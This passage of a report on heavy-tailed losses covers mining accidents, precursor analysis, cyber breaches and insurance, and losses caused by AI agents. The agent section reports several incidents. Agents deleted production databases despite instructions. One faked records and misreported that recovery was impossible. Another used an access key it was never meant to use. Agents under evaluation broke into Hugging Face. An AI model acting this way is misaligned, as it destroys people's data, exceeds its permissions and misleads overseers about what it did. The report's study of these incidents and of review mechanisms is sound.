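Yorio and Moore also grouped the mines by the number of working days lost to injuries, which gave a clearer triangle. After adjusting for hours worked, a mine with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year as a mine with none. Mines with 1 to 16 such days did not differ significantly from mines with none. This result deserves less weight because Yorio and Moore tried various groupings before choosing the ones they reported.

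They concluded that no fixed ratio exists. A mine that reduces its minor accidents should expect fewer deaths, but by "an unknown proportion". Even this cautious claim rests on an association. Unstable rock could cause both the minor accidents and the deaths at a mine, in which case better handrails would reduce only the minor accidents.

The study also treats a year with one death the same as a year with a disaster that kills many. It therefore tests whether small accidents forecast a fatal one, but not whether they forecast how large the worst one will be. The second question matters at least as much for estimating the worst year.

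The events without injury are the most informative part of the study. Heinrich's triangle has ten such events for every injury, but the mines reported only about one for every seven injuries. The law requires mines to report events without injury only if they are dangerous, such as fires, explosions and roof falls. About 75 percent of the ones in the sample were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, and Yorio and Moore note that these could easily have killed someone.

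### Near misses on the path to a disaster

A position between Heinrich and his critics is that a near miss is informative if it lies on the causal path to the disaster. A roof fall that hits nobody differs from a fatal one only in where the miners were standing, while a twisted ankle in the car park has no such connection to a roof fall. Manuele, one of the critics, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a source of high energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity.

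Texas City had many near misses of this kind. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. In nearly half of all startups, it stayed there for over an hour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005) found that the relief valves had probably opened several times before, and that BP had not investigated these startups as near misses. The drum and stack had been involved in eight previous incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

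These events hurt few people or none, so they hardly affected the injury rate. But each included one or more of the steps that led to the explosion. Hopkins (2009) points out that the Baker panel was content to count past events as long as they were the right kind, namely fires, explosions and hazardous releases.

The oil industry has since adopted this approach. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a 2010 standard with four tiers of indicators for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases). The first two tiers are suitable for national reporting, and individual sites use the other two internally. Since 2021, the standard has also required companies to weight these events by severity.

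Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close each serious event at a reactor came to damaging the core. Analysts use a model of the plant that contains the possible sequences of failures and the probability of each failure. They enter what went wrong, leave every other safeguard at its normal probability of failing, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

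A simplified example with invented numbers shows how estimating each event's chance of ending in core damage differs from counting events. A reactor loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The other generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and if it fails, operators have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. The event therefore had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in core damage. If both generators had been available and failed independently, the chance would have been 1 in 25,000. Either event would be counted as one power failure without injuries, although core damage was 50 times as likely with one generator under repair.

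In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No one was hurt. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that this damage and other faults at the plant had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000. By that measure, they were together as serious as 6,000 events that just qualify as precursors.

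This method cannot score a path to disaster that is missing from the analysts' model. At Texas City, the formal hazard reviews had not identified that an overfilled tower could release liquid through the drum and stack. A precursor analysis based on those reviews would have scored high liquid levels in the tower close to zero, however often they occurred.

### The same count with different causes

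Suppose two plants each have about 330 accidents a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss above $1 billion. Both then cut their accidents to 33 a year.

At the first plant, every accident has the same small chance of growing into a disaster. Preventing nine-tenths of the accidents lowers the chance of the billion-dollar loss to 1 in 10,000 per year. At the second plant, nearly all the accidents are slips and falls, while the billion-dollar loss would come from an overfilled tower. The expected number of losses above x is then the sum of two parts:

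λ(1 − F(x)) = λ_slips(1 − F_slips(x)) + λ_overfills(1 − F_overfills(x))

When x is $1 billion, the first part is practically zero, because no slip costs that much. The plant has reduced only λ_slips, so its chance of a billion-dollar loss is still 1 in 1,000.

The theorem gives the correct probability for either plant if λ and F are right. But it treats losses only as amounts, so it can't show which accidents share a cause with the disaster. The yearly counts can't show this either, because they are the same at both plants. An engineer could tell the plants apart by studying individual accidents or by checking how often the tower had come close to overflowing.

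## 2010 to 2026: how far single events dominate losses from software and cyber failures

Nobody has recorded enough losses from AI agents to estimate how heavy their tail is. The closest substitutes are losses from data breaches, ransomware attacks and software outages, which also arise in software and can reach many victims at once. Few victims publish what an incident cost them, so most statistical studies count stolen records or affected companies instead.

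### Records lost in data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), published in a physics journal in 2010, gives an early estimate. Maillart and Sornette studied the number of people whose personal data was exposed in each breach and found a Pareto-type tail with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was the same across types and sizes of organisation, and is at the lower end of Moscadelli's range for bank losses. Because it is below 1, the mean is infinite. With this exponent, doubling the length of the period multiplies the number of stolen records by about 2.7.

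A pure Pareto tail has no upper limit, but a breach cannot expose more records than an organisation holds. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) therefore fitted a Pareto distribution truncated at a maximum size to breaches from 2000 to 2015. The tail became heavier, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and that this maximum would grow by half within five years.

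This limit was far too low. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) used newer data that include a hack of 3 billion records and a 2014 hack of 1 billion. The data cover 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from January 2005 to September 2017. For the largest hacks since 2014, they estimated an α of about 0.35. A pure Pareto distribution fitted significantly worse than a truncated Pareto or a lognormal, and the data could not show which of those two fitted better. They now put the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records.

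Such a limit greatly changes forecasts. Wheatley and colleagues predicted how many records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of 2018, using an α of 0.35 and a maximum of 10 billion records per hack. Their median forecast was 0.5 billion, with a 1 percent chance of more than 11.4 billion. Without the maximum, the single-loss formula for about 40 hacks gives a 1 percent chance of more than 100 trillion records, or over 10,000 for every person on Earth.

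Because of the limit, the theorem also does not strictly apply. One hack can still cause nearly all of a loss of 5 billion records, but a total above 10 billion requires at least two hacks.

Trends in smaller breaches did not show how fast the largest ones were increasing. The yearly number of breaches above 50,000 records, from all causes, showed no trend. The number of hacks above 10,000 records increased by about 8 percent a year, and the number above 1 million by 19 percent.

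### From records to dollars

A breach ten times as large usually costs less than ten times as much. Wheatley and colleagues cite one analysis in which cost grows as the number of records raised to the power 0.76, and another, which includes larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3.

This makes the tail of the costs lighter than the tail of the sizes. If cost grows as size to the power b, a cost ten times as high requires a breach 10^(1/b) times as large. Such a breach is 10^(α/b) times as rare, so the tail exponent for costs is α/b. With α = 0.35, the cost exponent is 0.46 for the first analysis and 1.17 for the second. This calculation leaves out differences in cost between breaches of the same size.

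If the exponent is 0.46, one event dominates even in an ordinary year, because the year's total is on average only about 1.9 times its largest loss, however many breaches there are. If it is 1.17, the largest loss's share shrinks as the number of breaches grows, so one event would dominate mainly in very bad years.

Wheatley and colleagues roughly estimated that moderate breaches, those below 100,000 records, cost American companies a total of about $42 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for larger breaches. They assumed the same size and the same cost per record for every moderate breach, so the comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

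Dollar losses also vary widely. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with known losses, and their average cost was 47 times the median. A lognormal distribution with that ratio would have a σ of about 2.8. Its tail would be heavier than in Shevchenko's example with σ = 2, where the single-loss approximation worked well for 100 events a year. But this σ is inferred from the average and median of all the losses, and the far tail may differ.

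### From 5,000 insurance claims to 150 events

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to group cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by shared cause, based on descriptions of the claims. They linked more than 5,000 claims to just over 150 events, each with at least two victims. The researchers checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four errors.

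They measured the size of an event by its number of insured victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. Payments would have been a poor measure because insurers don't cover the part of a loss below the deductible or above the policy limit, and many claims were still open.

The best-fitting power law has a tail exponent of 0.74, so events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper reports 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted slightly better, but the differences were not significant.

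The theorem applies only to subexponential distributions, which include the power law and the lognormal but not the power law with a cutoff. The 150 events are too few to show whether there is a cutoff at sizes larger than any yet observed.

Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law to estimate how often much larger events would happen. Their reference point was MOVEit, a 2023 data theft through a flaw in widely used file-transfer software, which had the most victims in their data. They refitted the power law to 10,000 random resamples of the events and averaged the results:

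| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between such events | Standard deviation across the fits |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

If an event like MOVEit costs $2 billion and costs rise in proportion to victims, an event with 100 times as many victims would cost $200 billion. The researchers consider this manageable for insurers, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than that.

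The average return period of 206 years across the 10,000 fits understates the risk. Suppose one fit gives a return period of 50 years and another gives 1,000. Their average is 525 years, but the average yearly probability is 1.05 percent, or once in 95 years. An insurer that gives both fits equal weight should use the 95-year figure. For the same reason, the average yearly probability across all the fits must be higher than 1 in 206.

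The forecast also assumes that small and large events follow the same distribution, much as Heinrich assumed that minor and major injuries had the same causes. The historical record is a weak test of this assumption. Henderson and colleagues count nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, but their model predicts about one in 28 years. They note that most of the historical losses occurred before 2005, when computer worms spread much more easily.

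They also give a reason why the largest events could be rarer than a power law predicts. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard about the first victims switched off their own computers. Such a response slows an attack as it grows, which could produce the cutoff that they can neither confirm nor rule out from their data.

### NotPetya, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike

Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected public cost estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998. Each had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Six years had more than one such event, which makes it possible to compare the largest with the others:

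| Year | Largest event | Estimated cost | Cost of the other listed events | Largest event's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Klez | $18.9 billion | $4.8 billion | 80% |
| 2003 | SoBig | $37 billion | $30.2 billion | 55% |
| 2004 | MyDoom | $38 billion | $0.5 billion | 99% |
| 2007 | Storm Worm | $10 billion | $3 billion | 77% |
| 2017 | NotPetya | $10 billion | $4 billion | 71% |
| 2024 | CrowdStrike | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 40% |

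These shares overstate how much of all cyber losses came from one event, because the list leaves out every smaller event and every attack on a single victim. The list also has only two or three events for most of these years, so a large share is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

NotPetya, destructive software that spread to at least 65 countries in June 2017, cost two and a half times as much as WannaCry, a ransomware attack of the previous month. But Wheatley and colleagues put the worldwide cost of data breaches at roughly $100 billion a year, ten times the White House's $10 billion estimate for NotPetya. Published estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer chose the White House's as the most credible.

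Which event was the largest of 2024 depends on the loss estimates used. In February, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills for much of the American health system, and its systems were down for months. Johansmeyer used an early loss estimate of $1.6 billion. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, raised this estimate to $2.9 billion in October and finally to $3.1 billion, according to Healthcare Dive. The final figure would make the attack the largest event of the year in Johansmeyer's list, with 53 percent of the revised total.

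The $3.1 billion covers only UnitedHealth's own costs. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the company also lent $9 billion to doctors, hospitals and other care providers after the attack, and that they repaid half of it within the year. The loans are not losses, but they give an idea of how much income the outage delayed for those providers.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 125 affected companies among America's 500 largest, excluding Microsoft. With this figure, the outage is again the largest event of 2024, at 57 percent of the total.

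Johansmeyer preferred the lower figure of $1.7 billion, mainly because $5.4 billion seemed to conflict with insurers' estimates of their own losses. But insurers' losses are compatible with Parametrix's total of $5.4 billion if Parametrix was about right that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the damage, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports similar estimates of insured losses from two other firms. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analysts CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion.

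According to CIO Dive, CyberCube thought the 2024 CrowdStrike outage might be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. But Guy Carpenter estimated that it affected fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. The market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, so even an insured loss of $1.5 billion would equal only about a tenth of that. Neither 2017 nor 2024 was the kind of extreme year that the theorem describes.

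### Many claims, few losses

Resilience sells cyber insurance to mid-sized and large companies, whose average revenue is about $2 billion. According to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), extortion made up 5.8 percent of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73 percent of losses. The average extortion claim therefore cost about 44 times as much as the average of all other claims. Claims over the wrongful collection of data were nearly three times as common but caused only 4 percent of losses.

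These figures show that one type of claim dominates losses, but they do not show that a single event does. Fifty extortion attacks of equal size could also cause 73 percent of losses. The size of the largest attack would distinguish the two cases.

The report's figures for vendors, the outside companies that supply software and services, come closer to the theorem. Vendor incidents caused 81.5 percent of losses in the first half of 2024 and only 2.3 percent two years later. Percentages can mislead here because the total also changed, but one can convert them into dollars. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that led to a loss and by the average loss gives the total cost per 100 policies, from which the other costs in the table follow:

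| Per 100 policies | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 49.6 | 45.9 |
| Cost of all claims | $2.64 million | $730,000 |
| Vendor-related claims | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| Cost of vendor-related claims | $2.15 million | $17,000 |
| Cost of phishing, other social engineering and transfer fraud | $470,000 | $630,000 |

The number of claims fell by only 7 percent, but their cost fell by 72 percent. The number of vendor-related claims halved, and their cost fell by about 99 percent. The 2026 costs will rise as Resilience settles more claims, so the true declines in cost are smaller.

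Resilience attributes the fall in vendor losses to "an absence of a wide spread event, not a drop in exposure". Early 2024 included the attacks on Change Healthcare and on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. Both led to single claims of more than $10 million. The main vendor event of early 2026 was an attack on Canvas, a learning platform that thousands of schools and universities use. Canvas also went offline but came back before the waiting periods in typical policies ran out, so Resilience had no business interruption claims.

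The table also changes the meaning of the report's main finding, that losses from deceiving people rose from 17.7 to 85.3 percent of the total. In dollars per policy, these losses rose by only about a third. Their share grew so much mostly because the vendor losses disappeared. A company that followed only the percentages could conclude that vendors no longer mattered, when there had merely been no large vendor event in that period.

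Many of these losses involve criminals, but a mishap by an AI agent need not. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that incidents such as outages and the wrongful collection or processing of data accounted for a record 28 percent of the value of large claims in 2024. Large software losses therefore do not require an attacker, although the figure does not show how heavy their tail is.

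### One event or 15,000 claims

The attack on CDK Global in June 2024 disrupted about 15,000 dealerships for roughly two weeks. Johansmeyer's estimate of $1 billion implies an average cost of about $67,000 per dealership. An insurer that covered all of them could receive 15,000 modest claims, but in the model from the first section they are one loss event of $1 billion.

Suppose such an outage has a 1 percent chance each year. If the insurer treats each claim as a separate, independent event, it expects 150 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the 1-in-1,000-year total is less than $13 million. If the insurer instead treats the outage as one event, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the 1-in-1,000-year total is $1 billion.

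No single claim in this example is large, so a study of claim sizes would find a light tail. The danger is that many claims arrive together. Counting the outage as one event combines them into a single loss in the severity distribution, where the single-loss approximation can account for it.

Wheatley and colleagues note that one can treat a breach at a shared vendor as a single event or, more richly, as a set of dependent events at the vendor's customers. An insurer needs the second description to work out which customers would claim and how much. But it must then model how the claims depend on each other, because the formula λ(1 − F(x)) assumes they are independent.

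The right measure of an event also depends on who bears the loss. The CDK attack cost a single dealership about $67,000, whether 10 or 15,000 others were affected. The exponent of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found describes how the number of victims varies between events. This is relevant to an insurer, or to a vendor that must compensate its customers. A company that only uses the software has to estimate how much a failure could cost its own business, and the number of other victims helps little with that.

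Insurers now also face the question of whether single events could dominate losses from AI agents. In August 2026, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* reported that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions, with particular attention to cases where one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations at once.

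## 2025 and 2026: what is known about losses caused by AI agents

Most public knowledge about losses from AI agents comes from individual stories, often told by the people affected. Many are about deleted data. The stories usually give a date and a cause but rarely a total cost.

### Deleted databases and a lost television season

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for creating software. After nine days, the agent deleted an entire database of executive contacts, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Trout and colleagues add that the agent had instructions to freeze all changes, and that it faked about 4,000 records, which hid the loss.

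The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin wrote in a post that the rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, had worked after all (quoted in LatestLY, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund (SFist, 2025). He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases, which live services depend on (Fortune, 2025).

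A deletion at PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental businesses, did more damage. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, had a problem with its login details while working in the company's test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

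Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to commands sent by programs.

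Crane's post gives no total cost. Because the data was recovered, the damage was mainly a few days of disruption at PocketOS and its customers. Without the off-site copies, the nine-second deletion would have permanently erased three months of their records.

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same command. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The off-site copies might have saved that customer's data too. The case shows that the loss from a deletion depends heavily on what happens afterwards, whether a person or an agent sent the command.

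More recent reports describe losses that were at least partly permanent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that in July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

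Some harm is hard to express in dollars. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there is no agreed figure for the loss.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by Cyera, which sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count doesn't show how often such cases occur or how their costs are distributed. A rule of thumb from research on bank losses is to estimate the tail from the largest 1 to 5 percent of losses, which would be only two to nine of these cases even if every cost were known.

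### The few published costs

Xu and colleagues list several incidents with a dollar amount, and Crane's post mentions one more:

| What happened | Published cost |
|---|---|
| A shopping bot made a purchase on its own | $31 |
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | $812 |
| Lawyers filed a document with court cases that a chatbot had made up | $5,000 |
| An agent got stuck in a loop and used computing power without producing anything | about $47,000 |
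| An agent deleted a website's content management system | $57,000 |

The largest amount is about 1,800 times the smallest. But writers chose these cases as illustrations, so the list can't show how common losses of each size are. The two chatbots gave false information but took no action.

None of these amounts comes close to ruining a large company. This is weak evidence that ruinous losses are rare, because companies have good reasons not to disclose expensive failures. Published figures may also leave out staff time, lost customers and damage to other businesses. In the PocketOS case, the rental businesses bore part of the loss, so even a complete account of PocketOS's own losses would understate the total.

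### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues looked for a measure similar to road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents involving the most advanced general AI models and another of how much people use these models, and set both to 1 in 2023:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage | 1 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.196 | −56% |

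The estimate uses rounded annual growth rates of 100 percent for incidents and 350 percent for usage. At those rates, incidents double each year and usage grows 4.5-fold. Over two years, incidents grow about 4-fold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fall by about 80 percent (4/20 = 0.2).

The incident index averages four series: lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and incidents in a public database that relies largely on news reports. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending counted double. With any one series left out, the 2025 ratio is still only 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 value, so the decline doesn't depend on a single source.

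Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly values can't establish a statistical trend, and that the incident index mixes real harm with misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits. They also note that the public database probably misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would make the decline look larger than it is. But companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which would make the decline look smaller.

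A more basic problem is that the index contains little information about losses from agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures cover matters such as banned accounts, content moderation and reports of child abuse material. These mostly concern what users do with AI, not how often agents make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database. The only comparison within a single company also shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12 percent.

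The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and produced the index. The company benefits if other insurers and their customers believe that agents are becoming more reliable. The published sensitivity tests and list of biases make the result easier to judge, but someone without that interest still needs to check it.

If the index measured loss events, the expected number λ across the whole economy would have almost quadrupled. The expected number of very large losses, λ(1 − F(x)), would have grown by the same factor if the severity distribution had not changed. A company that used AI as much as before would have only a fifth as many incidents. But with a Pareto tail and α = 1.5, its chance of a very large loss would return to the old level if every incident became about three times as expensive. A falling incident rate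 is therefore little reassurance about the worst year unless severity stays roughly the same.

### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues believe that severity is rising, at least among the largest losses. They start with the Air Canada chatbot, which gave its false answer in 2022. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. In 2026, several families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect that such cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

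They also argue that people may give agents more important work before the agents are dependable enough for it, because models' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability in experiments. They add that Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which raises the damage that misuse or a mistake could do.

Trout and colleagues argue from cases and did not fit a distribution to the losses. They say only that a heavy tail could develop. The largest amounts are claims or predictions about lawsuits. The Air Canada and Google cases also involve false statements, so they are poor evidence about agents that delete files or move money.

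Even if each year's largest loss were reliably recorded, it could rise without any change in the severity distribution, because more incidents mean more chances for an extreme one. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, 3.77 times as many incidents make the typical largest loss about 2.4 times as large. Showing that severity had changed would require comparing losses of all sizes between years, or at least the number per thousand incidents that exceeded a fixed amount.

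Trout and colleagues explain why a heavy tail would be a problem for insurers. An insurer normally becomes safer as it sells more policies, because good and bad results partly cancel out. If one loss can exceed all the others combined, each new policy may add more risk of catastrophe than its premium covers. Insurance would then become very expensive, and few companies would buy it.

If an insurer sells 100 times as many independent policies, it collects 100 times the premiums. Under the single-loss formula, its 1-in-1,000-year loss grows by a factor of 100^(1/α), which is about 22 if α is 1.5 and 316 if α is 0.8. A bigger pool therefore needs more capital per policy if α is below 1. If α is above 1, it needs less, provided that one faulty model does not hit many customers at once. Some estimates of α for the number of victims in cyber events are below 1, but they don't cover dollar losses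 or mistakes by AI agents.

### Pricing a single run by what it could destroy

Xu and colleagues avoid the lack of loss records by estimating what each run of an agent could cost. A run is one task from start to finish, and its log lists everything the agent did. Their method has five steps:

1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
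2. It scores how irreversible the action is. Reading a file scores 0, changing a file with saved earlier versions 0.1, deleting something with a way to restore it 0.7, completing a payment 0.9 and deleting something permanently 1.
3. It multiplies this score by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the run the action came, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss.
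4. It combines the results into a score for the whole run, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions, and converts this into the probability of a loss.
5. It multiplies the probability by the expected size of the insured loss, which depends on the customer, the task, the assets at risk and the terms of the insurance.

Because step 3 is a multiplication, an action that anyone can fully undo adds nothing to the run's score, however much it affects. Irreversibility was also the most useful of the five scores in a simulation, where removing it lowered the correlation between the runs' estimated and true risk rankings from 0.95 to 0.75.

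One of their examples is an agent that fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a company's production database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check something. The ninth overwrites live records without a trial run and receives a risk score of 0.62, while the next highest score is 0.08. This brings the estimated probability of a loss to 22 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450.

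The premium for this single run would be $12,324 because it includes a charge for unusually large losses. Xu and colleagues assume that a short review by an engineer costs $80. The method triggers a review whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. Someone should clearly check this update before it runs, and the method is designed to stop the agent at that point.

The researchers tested this rule on 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks for agents. The rule sent 18.8 percent of runs to review and cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent, from roughly $11,000 to $3,069 per run. A simpler rule interrupted a run whenever the agent deleted something, changed a database or handled money. It interrupted 25.7 percent of runs and reduced the same average to $5,018. Accurate insurance prices without reviews did not reduce losses, because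 insurance only changes who pays.

The 25.7 percent is also a rough estimate of how often coding agents take actions that may be hard to reverse. It probably overstates the danger, because the program that sorts the actions relies partly on keywords and can misclassify ordinary code as a financial operation, and because many deletions in a coding task affect only temporary files.

Xu and colleagues used real logs but estimated the dollar losses rather than observing them. They assigned each run to a type of customer and assumed how much a failure would cost and how much of that cost a review would prevent. The 72 percent figure therefore depends on these assumptions as well as on the agents' behaviour. An expert accepted 295 of 300 sample labels unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that this check does not confirm the size of the losses. The risk score predicts failure only modestly.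 Given one failed and one successful coding run, it ranks the failed run as riskier 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The worst 5 percent of 1,000 runs is also only 50 runs. For a company with 5,000 errors a year, the single-loss formula requires the size of an error that happens once in 5 million errors. An estimate for an error that rare depends far more on the assumed severity distribution than on the logged data.

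In their simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues used lognormal distributions, with an average claim of about $24,300 for coding (σ = 1) and $501,000 for financial tasks (σ = 1.5). The table compares these with Pareto distributions that have the same averages and α = 1.5:

| Size of a single claim | Lognormal, as assumed | Pareto with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, above $1 million | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 760 |
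| Coding, above $10 million | 1 in 28 billion | 1 in 24,000 |
| Financial, above $100 million | 1 in 107,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Financial, above $460 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 79,000 |

The last row is the roughly $460 million that the American firm Knight Capital lost in 2012 because of faulty trading software. Xu and colleagues cite this case as a guide to the upper tail of financial losses, yet a claim of that size is almost impossible under the distribution they assume. The comparison shows how little an average claim reveals about the largest ones, although Knight's software was not an AI agent and one famous case can't show which distribution is right.

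The researchers present their figures as a way to compare rules for pricing and review, not as final insurance rates. They limit the method to agents with a fixed kind of task and restricted permissions, because only such agents produce runs that an insurer can meaningfully compare. The method does not cover agents that set their own goals.

### Why claims data are scarce

Xu and colleagues had no settled insurance claims involving agents to work from. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistake under an ordinary cyber or professional liability policy may never record it as an AI loss, which helps explain the lack of claims data.

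Even lawsuits are hard to count. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, 140 percent more than in 2024. The litigation database behind their own index contains only 411 distinct cases, of which 173 concern generative AI or similar systems and date from 2023 to 2025. The sources may define an AI lawsuit differently, but a gap this large makes any rate based on lawsuits doubtful.

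Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool records of incidents and near misses, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. They point to a project in which American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists shared confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Anaesthesia-related deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and experts widely credit the project with part of the improvement.

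The basic procedure in anaesthesia changed slowly over decades, but AI agents change within months, so insurers may learn little about the agents of 2027 from a 2025 claim. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test agents directly, with realistic tasks and deliberate attempts to make them fail. Such tests can quickly reveal common weaknesses. But running 1,000 tasks is unlikely to trigger an error that happens once in 5 million, and insurers can't learn from a safe test environment what that error would cost a real company.

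### Reasons for a heavy tail and for a bounded one

Speed is one reason to expect some very large losses. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person deleting files one at a time may notice the mistake early, but an agent can finish before anyone looks, so the damage depends on how much it can access. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to continue and may make things worse.

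The systems an agent can reach vary widely between companies, and even between access keys at the same company. Most keys may open only a test folder, while a few open everything. If agents occasionally misuse a random key, the same mistake will cause losses ranging from nothing to the value of the whole database. The number of customers who depend on the database multiplies the damage.

Permissions can also set an upper limit on losses. If a bank refuses to let an agent pay out more than $10,000 a day, no error can directly cost more than that in a day. This removes the tail of direct payments, whatever their distribution was before. The limit works only if the bank enforces it. Crane's agent was given written instructions not to take destructive actions unless asked, but it did so anyway. The key it found would have been harmless if Railway had restricted it to managing web addresses.

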